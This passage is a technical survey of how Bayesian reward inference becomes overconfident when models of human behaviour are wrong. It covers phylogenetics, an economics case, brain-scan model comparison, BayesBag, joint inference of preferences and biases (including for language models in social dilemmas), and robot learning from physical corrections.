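A longer record removes the disagreement between samples, but nearly all of them then support the wrong reward. After about 6,800 choices, or six years at three a day, the wrong reward would have a posterior probability above 99 percent in about 98 percent of samples, and the right reward would in fewer than 1 percent.

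### Trees that win by chance

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain a long-standing puzzle in biology. A phylogenetic tree shows how species branched off from their common ancestors. To infer the tree from DNA, biologists need an evolutionary model, which is a rule for how DNA changes along the branches. They want to know the tree, and the evolutionary model has the same role as a human model in reward inference.

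The first Bayesian analysis of this kind used 739 DNA sites from five species of great ape. It produced a biologically reasonable tree with a posterior probability of 0.9999, which Yang and Zhu call uncomfortably high for so little data. Probabilities of 100 percent have since become so common that biologists often report only those below 100 percent. Some of these high probabilities must be spurious, because researchers have obtained conflicting trees, each with extremely high support, by changing the evolutionary model or by switching from DNA to the proteins it encodes.

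To find out when this happens, Yang and Zhu classify comparisons by how the candidates relate to the truth and to each other. They call two models equally right if both can match the true distribution, and equally wrong if both miss it by the same KL divergence. Two models are distinct if they still make different predictions after each has been tuned as well as possible, and indistinct if their predictions then coincide. Large data sets produce three kinds of behaviour, which they label good, bad and ugly:

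| Label | Candidates | Example | Posterior probability in large data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Identical, or overlapping at the best fit | Fair coin; heads between 40 and 60 percent, or anywhere from 0 to 100 | Settles on a fixed value, here 5/6 for the narrower range |
| Bad | Equally right, or equally wrong but indistinct | Accurate balance; one model says it reads too low, the other too high, by an unknown amount | Varies between 0 and 1 from one data set to the next |
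| Ugly | Equally wrong and distinct | Fair coin; 40 or 60 percent heads | Close to 0 in half the data sets and close to 1 in the other half |

In the balance example, both models can shrink their bias towards zero, so they end up describing the data in nearly the same way and it hardly matters which one wins. The choice does matter for the coin models, which stay at 40 percent and 60 percent however many tosses there are.

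A bias library with fixed settings resembles the coin. If the settings are adjustable, both rewards can sometimes predict exactly 38 percent healthy picks, and the library can then resemble the overlapping ranges in the first row. In that case, the posterior on the woman's reward would stop jumping between samples and settle on a value that depends on how much prior probability each model places near 38 percent.

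Yang and Zhu tested the classification on simulated DNA. They generated sequences for four species from a star tree, in which all four branches meet at a single point, and then compared only the three trees that sort the species into pairs, none of which was correct. The simulated DNA changed faster at some sites than at others, but the analysis assumed a single rate. Because of that mistake, the best fit for each tree included a short internal branch that did not exist, which made the three trees equally wrong and distinct. The theory predicts that in large data sets one tree takes nearly all the probability, and that each tree does so a third of the time. The simulations agreed. The spurious branch corresponds to the woman's spurious taste for tempting food.

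A further simulation had a true tree with a very short internal branch, again analysed with the wrong evolutionary model. The true tree was now slightly less wrong than its two rivals. Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 data sets of each size:

| DNA sites | Data sets giving a wrong tree over 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

Confident mistakes became more than four times as common when the number of sites increased from 1,000 to 10,000. The extra data made the random part of the log odds larger, and the true tree's small advantage was not yet enough to outweigh it.

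Another possible explanation for the extreme probabilities is that neighbouring DNA sites may depend on one another, so treating them as independent exaggerates the amount of information. Yang and Zhu point out that the problem should then be worse in protein-coding genes, where sites interact more, but the evidence suggests the opposite. They also take seriously the defence that Bayes' rule is working correctly and the user is at fault for leaving out the true model. Giving the star tree some prior probability resolves the paradox, much as adding a 50 percent model would for the coin. But a star tree may be biologically implausible, and the resulting probabilities are extremely sensitive to the prior.

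### An economic model that wins only in some samples

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same instability in published research. Their first case concerns a model of the US economy that Smets and Wouters (2007) fitted to seven time series in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*. The model includes many frictions, such as wages and prices that adjust slowly, and Smets and Wouters investigated which of them matter. Models of this kind are standard tools for policy analysis at central banks and finance ministries.

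The comparison set a base model against eight variants that each fix some of its parameters at chosen values. The probabilities calculated from the published marginal likelihoods were 0.99 for one variant, 0.01 for the base model and almost zero for the other seven. Oelrich and colleagues then estimated how much these probabilities would vary between samples. They used the bootstrap, which creates artificial data sets by drawing repeatedly from the real one. They drew blocks of consecutive observations rather than single ones because economic data depend on their own recent past.

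Only 35 percent of 1,000 bootstrap samples gave any model a probability above 0.99, and five models reached that level across those samples. In a large fraction of the samples, a variant with almost no probability in the original data received more than 0.9. Oelrich and colleagues remark that Smets and Wouters seem not to have been impressed by their own winning model, since they kept using the base model for the rest of their paper.

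The bootstrap only imitates new data, and we can't rerun the US economy to check how well it does so. Still, a probability of 0.99 should mean that the rival models are nearly ruled out, but here a modest resampling of the same history made them plausible again.

### Brain scans, and whether everyone shares one model

The second case concerns how the brain processes speech. Three regions, known as P, A and F, respond when people hear intelligible words. To find out where the sound signal enters this network, Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, combined 7 possible patterns of entry with 64 patterns of connection, giving 448 models. For each entry pattern, they added up the probabilities of the 64 models that shared it, much as BMA adds up a reward's probability over human models.

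On the assumption that every participant's brain followed the same model, region P alone had a probability of 1.00 and was favoured over its nearest rival, region A alone, by about 100 billion to one. Oelrich and colleagues removed a duplicated participant and resampled the remaining 25 people 10,000 times. Even after summing over 64 connection patterns, most samples strongly favoured P, but a substantial minority conclusively supported A, and few fell in between.

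The odds were so extreme partly because assuming a shared model means multiplying the evidence from all participants together. Penny and colleagues also analysed the same data while letting people differ. They estimated that P alone was the right pattern for 44 percent of the population and A alone for 27 percent. They put the probability that P was the most common pattern at 0.78, so P was still the favourite but no longer nearly certain. A system that pools many users' behaviour under one human model makes the same assumption as the analysis that produced the probability of 1.00.

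Letting the best model differ between people introduces another difficulty, which Penny and colleagues illustrate with 17 hypothetical participants. Model 1 best describes seven of them and model 2 best describes ten, so model 2 leads. Then model 3 is added, which closely resembles model 2 and better describes four of its ten participants. The split becomes seven, six and four, so model 1 now leads although no one's behaviour has changed. Penny and colleagues propose grouping similar models into families and comparing the families. In a bias library, this would stop near-copies of one bias from splitting its support, though someone would still have to decide which models are near-copies.

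### What makes the log odds vary so much

To find the sources of overconfidence, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for linear regression. The Bayes factor $B_{12}$ is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, so its logarithm equals the log odds when the models start out equally likely. Suppose both models assume random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, while the true noise has variance $\sigma_*^2$. Over repeated samples,

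$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln B_{12})=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is model $i$'s closest possible approximation to the true average outcomes, and the squared distance between $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ measures how much these best approximations differ. The matrix $H_i$ turns the observed data into model $i$'s fitted values. The last factor, the sum of the squared entries of $H_1-H_2$, measures the flexibility that the models don't share.

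Under the formula, overconfidence is likely when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, are flexible in ways they do not share, or assume less random variation than there really is. The variance has no term for either model's distance from the truth, but that distance matters indirectly, because models that are all far from the truth can be farther from one another.

The disagreement between models matters most for a bias library. Statisticians often advise choosing a few very different models to span the range of what is plausible. Oelrich and colleagues accept this advice when many intermediate models, preferably a continuum, can fill the gaps. They warn that a small set of widely separated models is highly likely to give overconfident probabilities. A library containing noisy rationality, hyperbolic discounting and one or two other named biases, each at a few fixed settings,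 is such a set.

The meal example has a simpler version of the first term. With $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the two predicted rates of healthy picks and $p$ for the real one, the variance of the log odds is

$$n\,p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}-\ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}\right]^2$$

For predictions of 25 and 55 percent, this gives the standard deviation of 10.9 at 300 choices. If the two pairs had predicted 33 and 43 percent, they would again have been nearly tied, but the standard deviation would have been only 3.6. One of the two rewards would then have received more than 99 percent probability in about one sample in five, compared with about seven in ten for the original pairs.

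A human model with $\beta$ set too high underestimates the noise in people's choices, so each inconsistent choice moves the odds too far. In Yang and Zhu's balance example, assuming too small a measurement error likewise pushes the posterior probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Oelrich and colleagues proved their result for linear regression with known noise, so it applies to models of human choice only by analogy. Their economic example also complicates the advice about separation, because its nine models look alike. They extend the formula to several outcomes and find that disagreement about particular combinations of outcomes can matter far more than disagreement about others. Two human models might likewise agree about most of a person's day and still have posterior probabilities that swing widely because of the few choices on which they differ.

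### BayesBag: averaging over resampled data

One response to a posterior that changes this much between samples is to average it over many samples. Only one real data set exists, so the extra ones have to come from the bootstrap. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, develop this method, which Bühlmann had named BayesBag. In the meal example, an analyst would draw 300 choices at random, with replacement, from the 300 recorded ones, so some lunches would appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst would calculate the usual posterior from the resampled data, repeat the process about 100 times and average the posteriors.

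If exactly 114 of the woman's 300 picks were healthy, ordinary BMA gives the wrong reward a probability of 99.4 percent. In the resampled records, the number of healthy picks varies about as much as it would in fresh data, so many of those records favour the right reward. The bagged probability of the wrong reward is about 68 percent.

Huggins and Miller work out the large-sample behaviour for two equally wrong models. The ordinary probability goes to 0 or 1. If each resampled record is as long as the original, the bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the resampled records instead become a vanishing fraction of the original's length, but not too quickly, the bagged probability converges to one half, even if the prior favoured one of the models.

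For models that are not quite tied, Huggins and Miller describe the evidence by an effect size $\eta$, the mean of the log odds divided by their standard deviation. In their large-sample approximation, the ordinary posterior probability of the better-fitting model is close to 1 with probability $\Phi(\eta)$ and close to 0 otherwise, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bagged probability is instead

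$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{c}\,W\right),\qquad W\sim\mathcal N(\eta,1)$$

where $c$ is the length of a resampled record divided by the length of the original. With $\eta=2$ and $c=1$, ordinary BMA overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about 1 data set in 50. The bagged posterior gives that model even 90 percent in only about 7 in 100,000.

The meal example at 300 choices has $\eta=5.1/10.9$, or 0.47. By this approximation, about 3 percent of samples would give the wrong reward a bagged probability above 99 percent, compared with 52 percent under ordinary BMA. Fewer than 1 sample in 300 would give the right reward a probability that high, compared with the 19 percent that do so by luck under ordinary BMA.

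Huggins and Miller also tried the method on DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five evolutionary models. For each model they found the smallest set of trees holding 99 percent of the posterior probability, then measured how far the sets overlapped. Under the ordinary posterior, the simplest model's set overlapped with any other by at most 0.2 percent, so at least one model in each such pair gave nearly all its probability to false trees. Under BayesBag, overlaps were typically between 30 and 50 percent. Spreading probability thinly over a huge number of trees would also create overlap, so they checked for this and found that, for every model but one, the bagged posterior still gave substantial probability to the two trees that were most probable under the most flexible DNA model.

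When one of the candidates is correct, BayesBag is less confident in it than BMA is. Huggins and Miller say the loss of confidence is slight when the resampled records are nearly as long as the original, and their regression simulations support this for most variables. The loss can be larger when the evidence is only moderate. If the meal library includes the true strong-temptation model and 38 of the first 100 picks are healthy, BMA gives the right reward a probability of about 98 percent and BayesBag about 88 percent. Shorter resampled records protect better against wrong models but reduce confidence more when a model is right. For $N$ observations, Huggins and Miller suggest a length of $N^{0.95}$ by default and $N^{0.75}$ when the models are badly wrong and data are plentiful. With 300 choices, these lengths are about 226 and 72.

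BayesBag also requires about 100 posterior calculations where BMA needs one, although they can run in parallel. Its theory covers only independent observations. A driver's successive turns depend on one another, so resampling them one at a time would destroy the route. Drawing blocks of consecutive observations, as Oelrich and colleagues did with the economic data, is a natural alternative, but Huggins and Miller leave the theory for that case to future work.

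Resampling adds no information about which reward is right. When the least-wrong pair has the wrong reward, almost every resampled version of a long enough record also favours that pair. With exactly 38 percent healthy picks and full-length resampling, the bagged probability of the wrong reward passes 99 percent after about 7,400 choices, compared with 269 for ordinary BMA.

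## Inferring preferences and biases together: a procrastinating student, a gridworld and language models

Resampling cannot add a bias that the library lacks. A more direct remedy is to add likely biases to the library and infer them jointly with the reward, using a person's recorded behaviour to help estimate how much of it comes from a bias. Researchers have done this for procrastination, temptation and false beliefs, and more recently for the choices of language models. Joint inference can correct a badly wrong result if the library contains roughly the right bias, but it can still fail when a reward and a bias explain the same behaviour equally well.

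### A student who works on the last day

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a student, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or waits. Working lowers her utility by 1 and later brings her a reward $R$, which the system tries to infer. Each day of delay reduces the reward slightly, and she can't earn it after the deadline. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

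A perfectly rational student would never do this. She would work on the first day if $R$ outweighed the effort, since waiting gains her nothing, and would never work if the effort outweighed $R$. After one day of waiting, an observer who assumes she is rational would therefore conclude that she does not care much about the task.

The first of the two models that Steinhardt and Evans compare is called "Optimal", but it assumes noisy rationality and infers $R$ and the amount of noise together. After six days of waiting, it assigns very high probability to $R$ being smaller than the cost of the work. When Alice works on the last day, its estimate of $R$ rises back to just above the prior mean. No steady preference explains eight days of waiting followed by a day of work, so the model attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise, and very noisy choices provide almost no evidence about what a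 person wants.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how one choice can undo so much apparent evidence. Suppose the model allows four kinds of student, all equally likely at the start. On any given day, a careful student who cares about the task has a 90 percent chance of working, and a careful student who does not care has a 0.1 percent chance. A very noisy student has a 50 percent chance, whether she cares or not.

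The careful student who does not care would wait for six days with probability 99.4 percent. Each kind of noisy student would do so with probability 1.6 percent, and the careful student who cares with a probability of one in a million. After the six days, the model therefore gives a 98 percent probability that Alice does not care. But her work on the ninth day multiplies the likelihood of the careful student who does not care by 0.001 and that of each noisy student by 0.5. The noisy students together now have about 80 percent of the probability, split evenly between caring and not caring.

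The second model, "Possibly Discounting", also allows hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. Suppose finishing the paper is worth 2.6, the reward arrives the day after the work, and a delay of $d$ days multiplies value by $1/(1+d)$. Working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2, or 0.30. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3, or about 0.37, so Alice puts it off. The same is true every day until the ninth, when she can no longer delay and working, at 0.30, is better than not working, at 0.

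This Alice is Naive because each day she expects to keep to her plan for the next day. A Sophisticated student with the same numbers would foresee the delays and do the work on day three.

Waiting no longer implies indifference, because a procrastinator who cares a great deal also waits. Steinhardt and Evans find that the model with discounting never becomes confident that Alice does not care. To add discounting to the simplified version, let a procrastinator who cares wait with probability 95 percent on each of the first eight days and work with probability 95 percent on the last. A discounting student who does not care works with probability 0.1 percent on any day, and all six kinds start equally likely. The probability that Alice does not care then changes as follows:

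| Record so far | Four kinds, no discounting | Six kinds, with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Six days of waiting | 98% | 73% |
| Eight days of waiting | 99.6% | 75% |
| Eight days of waiting, then work | 60% | 0.6% |

If discounting is missing, the system is confidently wrong for most of the nine days and ends up almost completely uncertain. A longer deadline would make this worse. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between their two models would grow with the number of days, and the simplified version suggests one way this could happen. If the deadline were 20 days away, a very noisy student would have only about a one in 500,000 chance of waiting through the first 19. A rare slip would then be a likelier explanation for the last day's work, so the model without discounting would still assign a 99.9 percent probability to Alice not caring.

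Many records would not include the last day. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services usually hold short snapshots of many people and seldom follow one person through a long project. A snapshot of one random day out of Alice's nine would have an eight-in-nine chance of showing her waiting.

Even a complete record may contain few actions that reveal the goal. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the person plans could easily do worse, and Bayes' rule would then favour the wrong reward. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, but this requires knowing which predictions those are.

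### Doughnuts, false beliefs and human judges

Evans and colleagues apply joint inference to short walks on a grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at once and regrettable soon afterwards. The walker is noisily rational, but discounts the future. For a walker at location $s$ who considers an action $a$ that lies $d$ steps in the future, the expected value is

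$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the undiscounted value of the action, $k$ is the strength of discounting, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next location and action. The two kinds of discounter differ only in how they predict $a'$. A Naive walker assumes that its future choices will follow today's priorities, so it keeps counting the delay from today. A Sophisticated walker resets the delay to zero for each future choice, because it will be making that choice in the present.

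An example with invented values shows the effect. A doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −2 one step later, while the cafe is worth 1 on arrival and 7 one step later. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 4 in total and the cafe 8. With $k=1$, a walker four steps from the doughnuts and six from the cafe values the doughnut at 0.87 and the cafe at 1.02, and so sets out for the cafe. Three steps later, the doughnuts are one step away and the cafe is three steps away. The walker now values the doughnut at 2.33 and the cafe at 1.65, and so goes in for a doughnut.

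The system infers together how much the walker values each restaurant, which restaurants the walker believes are open, how strongly the walker discounts, how noisy the choices are, and whether the walker is a Naive discounter, a Sophisticated one or neither. Each unknown starts with a uniform prior over a limited range. Evans and colleagues divide the continuous unknowns into a grid and calculate the posterior over it exactly.

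These inferences depend on one another. Suppose the walker is known to have accurate beliefs, and heads for the cafe but stops for a doughnut. The system then infers that the choices are very noisy or that the walker is Naive. If the walker is Naive, the cafe must be worth more than the doughnut to explain the choice of route, but not much more, or the walker would have resisted the doughnut.

The clearest test uses three walks by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the cafe. On the third walk, the person takes a long route that avoids passing the doughnut shop, which makes sense for a Sophisticated walker trying to avoid temptation. The joint model gives a 59 percent probability (plus or minus 5 points) that the person prefers the cafe, even though they went to the doughnut shop more often. This figure rises if heavy noise has a lower prior probability.

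When Evans and colleagues leave time inconsistency out of the library, the model draws the opposite conclusion from the same three walks and infers a preference for doughnuts. It can explain the detour only as noise, which also makes its predictions of later choices vague. As in the lunch example, a model that leaves out temptation attributes its effects to a preference for the tempting food.

If the library left out false beliefs, the system could infer from a person's walk to a closed restaurant that they like walking, as Steinhardt and Evans point out. Other lapses are harder to add to a library. If a person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, a system might infer that they like resetting passwords. Discounting and ordinary false beliefs do not explain why people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

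To check the joint model's conclusions, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the cafe before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker yielded to temptation or took a detour to avoid it.

In a second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the walk that ended in a doughnut and 40 for the detour. The model's three leading explanations matched people's in each case, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both. Temptation scores lower in the model because it produces these walks only for a narrow range of restaurant values, which reduces its marginal likelihood.

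Finally, 50 people judged the three walks together, and 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the walker preferred the cafe. This is close to the model's 59 percent, but the interval includes an even split, so it is weak evidence that people in general would think so. The agreement is also a limited check on the model's accuracy, because the researchers drew the walks and there was no real walker whose preference could be compared with the model's answer. A model that agrees with human judges has assumptions like theirs, which could be wrong. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

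### Language models in social dilemmas

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses joint inference to estimate language models' preferences when their aims conflict. Here a reward is a numerical description of a language model's choices, and a model of how those choices depart from perfect planning takes the place of the human model.

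The experiments tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games. In the public goods game, a contributed token benefits both players but returns less than one token to the contributor. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risk a loss if they contribute too little. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game lasts one to five rounds. Each round, the language model receives ten tokens and chooses a number from 0 to 10, playing against a scripted partner whose rule it is given.

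The reward has four adjustable parts. Let $X$ be the player's own total payoff, $Y$ the partner's, and $E$ the effect on the environment. Then

$$U=\frac{w_{\text{money}}\,(X+g\,(Y-X))+w_{\text{env}}\,E-w_{\text{equal}}\,|X-Y|}{10}$$

The three weights $w$ are for money, the environment and equality, and $g$ is the share of the money weight given to the partner's payoff. The absolute values of the three weights must add up to one. Without that rule, doubling all three weights and halving $\beta$ would leave every choice probability unchanged.

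Five mechanisms then translate the reward into choices. One is noisy rationality, with its parameter $\beta$. The second discounts later rounds, and the third allows some choices to consider only the current round. The fourth is a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and the fifth is an occasional lapse in which all 11 actions are equally likely. The probability of an action is

$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big]+\frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

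where $\epsilon$ is the lapse rate, $\omega$ is the probability of planning only one step, and $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are the choice probabilities with full and one-step planning. This is one model with adjustable parts, whereas a bias library is a list of separate models. But the posterior for the reward averages over the strength of every mechanism, much as BMA averages over models.

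Whether a contribution is generous or merely far-sighted depends on these mechanisms. Consider a two-round public goods game in which each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's previous contribution. A player who contributes a token in the first round loses 0.4 immediately but gains 0.8 in the second, when the partner contributes in return. A selfish player therefore contributes in the first round if they plan ahead, but not if they consider only the current round.

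Now suppose that each token also does one unit of environmental damage. If the model included neither short-sighted planning nor discounting, an environmental weight above one sixth would explain the short-sighted player's refusal to contribute, so a short-sighted selfish player could be mistaken for an environmentalist. To guard against this confusion, the experiments include games in which contributions help the environment. An environmentalist contributes in those games, but a short-sighted selfish player still does not.

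To compare versions of their model, Abels and colleagues fitted each one to three quarters of the game scenarios and predicted choices in the rest, rotating the scenarios so that each was held out once. They gave the language models 24 personas, such as one that cares only about its own payoff, and 23 of these had definite intended weights. Inferring the reward and the mechanisms together predicted held-out choices better than fixing the reward at its intended weights and fitting only the mechanisms, in all three games and on all six measures. An optimal planner with a fitted reward but no mechanisms also did worse than joint inference on most measures.

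These comparisons concern prediction. Abels and colleagues do not report whether the estimated preferences changed when they removed a mechanism, so the study does not show how much a missing mechanism would distort the inferred reward. They do warn about the risk. A small contribution could come from little concern for others, short-sighted planning or discounting. If the partner's rule were unknown, a language model's mistaken expectations about the partner could also distort the estimate of its preferences.

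The personas can be used to partly check the inferred weights, since the intended weights are known even if the language models do not fully adopt them. The correlation between intended and inferred weights was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. For a persona that should care only about the environment, the average inferred environmental weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. In that game, the language models may have followed the instruction less closely, or the assumed reward and mechanisms may have described their choices less well.

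Parameters fitted in one game also generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as an optimal planner that used the intended weights did. This is good evidence that the fitted model captures something stable about behaviour, but weaker evidence about the reward. Abels and colleagues transferred the reward and the mechanisms together, so an error in one could offset an error in the other in both games. They acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

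### When a reward and a bias fit equally well

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour leaves every reward possible, so data alone cannot separate preferences from biases. They spend much of their paper explaining why favouring simple explanations does not help.

The argument uses three explanations that fit any policy $\pi$. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both the reward and the planner of the second.

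These explanations are close to the simplest possible. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest program that describes something. Any planner $p$ and reward $r$ that fit the behaviour can generate the policy, since one only has to run the planner on the reward. In any reasonable programming language, then,

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,r)+c$$

for some small constant $c$. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself, and each of the three adds only a few lines to that description.

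A sensible explanation probably needs much more, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions count as mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about this differ between cultures and can change when they hear a new argument. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but argue that neither change solves the problem.

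A bias library excludes the absurd planners by not listing them. But it may still contain two sensible pairs that give every observed action the same probability. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative probability exactly where it began:

$$\frac{P(r_1,M_1\mid D)}{P(r_2,M_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(r_1,M_1)}{P(r_2,M_2)}$$

This holds even if one of the two pairs is true. In the M-closed situation, the true model is in the library, but the data may not be enough to identify it.

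The woman who picks the healthy meal 38 percent of the time becomes a case of this kind once the human models have adjustable settings. Suppose noisy rationality with a preference for tempting food allows any rate of healthy picks from 0 to 50 percent, and the temptation model with a preference for healthy food allows any rate from 20 to 60 percent, with all rates in each range equally likely. The true explanation is now in the library. Both models can match 38 percent exactly, so the result depends on how much prior probability each places near that rate. The temptation model spreads its probability over 40 percentage points and noisy rationality over 50, so the odds are 5 to 4 in favor of the temptation model. The system settles on a probability of about 56 percent that she prefers healthy food.

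If a more cautious analyst allowed the temptation model any rate from 0 to 100 percent, the same record would give a probability of 33 percent. The system would then rate the wrong reward as more likely because the analyst was less sure how strong temptation can be. Neither figure would change much, however many more lunches the system observed.

### Assumptions that can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that reward inference is hopeless, because people routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Behaviour and simplicity alone cannot produce that agreement, so people must share further assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer rewards.

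Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions in practice in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They replaced the list of biases with a neural network that learns how a person plans, and assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption alone does not rule out a reversed reward, so they added either the assumption that the person is close to rational or a set of tasks in which the person's reward is already known.

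The people were simulated walkers in small mazes. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or Naive or Sophisticated discounters. Each of the six came with and without random noise. After inferring a reward, the system planned the best route for it, and Shah and colleagues scored that route by the walker's true reward. These are the averages over all 12 walkers:

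| Method | Share of the maximum true reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Without the rational starting point, joint learning recovered a nearly worthless reward but predicted actions better. For the rational walker without noise, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly in new mazes, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from a rational planner. An analyst who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worse reward.

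Starting near rationality worked partly because most of these walkers were close to rational. Someone who makes the worse choice most of the time, like the woman at the lunch counter, is a harder case. For a rational walker without noise, an exact planning model recovered 98 percent of the maximum reward, while the learned planners, which used the flexible network, recovered less than 90 percent. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the neural planners of 2019. They also call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks, since people may have different habits in different areas of life.

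### Evidence from known rewards and other situations

If a system is given what someone wants in one task, it can use that task to estimate their biases. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) do this for memory in *More Than Irrational*. Their simulated user looks at an object in one room of a maze and must remember it to choose the correct exit. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. The system is given the maze, the reward and the form of the memory model, so it only has to infer that chance. The average error of its estimate fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and by 95 percent within 78. For a while, the system could not tell whether one user's chance of forgetting was 40 percent, the true value, or 60 percent, since both produce similar behaviour.

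Some biases are harder to infer from behavior than others, even when the reward is known. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook certain objects, and estimated these tendencies from 125 short drives each. Their estimates were more accurate for a tendency to ignore traffic cones than for a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried ten times the penalty if hit. When the penalty is high, a driver has a strong reason to attend to the object despite the bias, so a bias that could do serious harm seldom affects the driving and is harder to estimate.

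Another source of evidence is the process that produces the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who decides to stay in the game. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In this game the two rewards are opposites, yet both lead to the same action. If she were a computer program, someone could read its code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from the opponent's behavior, and whether it stays in when it expects to win or to lose. This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables to read.

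Observing people in other situations is more practical. A bias library limits what each human model can predict when circumstances change, so two pairs that agree at the lunch counter may disagree elsewhere. Suppose the woman can also order lunch a day ahead, when the tempting meal is not in front of her, and picks the healthy one 75 percent of the time. A strong-temptation model with a preference for healthy food can predict both this rate and her rate at the counter. Noisy rationality with a preference for tempting food predicts that she picks the healthy meal 38 percent of the time in both situations. The difference in KL divergence is 0.28 nats per advance order, so about 16 advance orders would turn even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of the right reward.

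That conclusion depends on the library's assumption that her advance orders are the better guide to what she wants. In another human model, she could really prefer the tempting meal and order the healthy one in advance out of guilt, which fades by lunchtime. With suitable settings, this model would predict the same 75 and 38 percent. Her regret after the tempting meal counts against this model only if the system also assumes that regret reflects her preferences rather than the same guilt.

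## Robots that treat unexplained behaviour as noise

A bias library covers only the biases someone thought to include. Roboticists often use a safeguard that needs no such list. Their systems infer the person's noise level along with the reward, so a person whose behaviour fits no candidate reward looks very noisy, and the system relies less on what it has inferred. This works well when the unexplained behaviour looks random under the system's model, but fails when a bias consistently pushes choices in a direction that some other reward would also explain.

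### A joint belief over reward and noise

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed the method for a robot arm that people guide by hand. The arm carries a cup, and its designers assume that three features of its path could matter to the person: wasted motion, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the three features of a path $x$, measured so that lower is better, and $\theta$ for the weights the person gives them. The reward is then $-\theta\cdot\Phi(x)$, and noisy rationality gives the path the probability

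$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{\exp(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x))}{\sum_{x'}\exp(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x'))}$$

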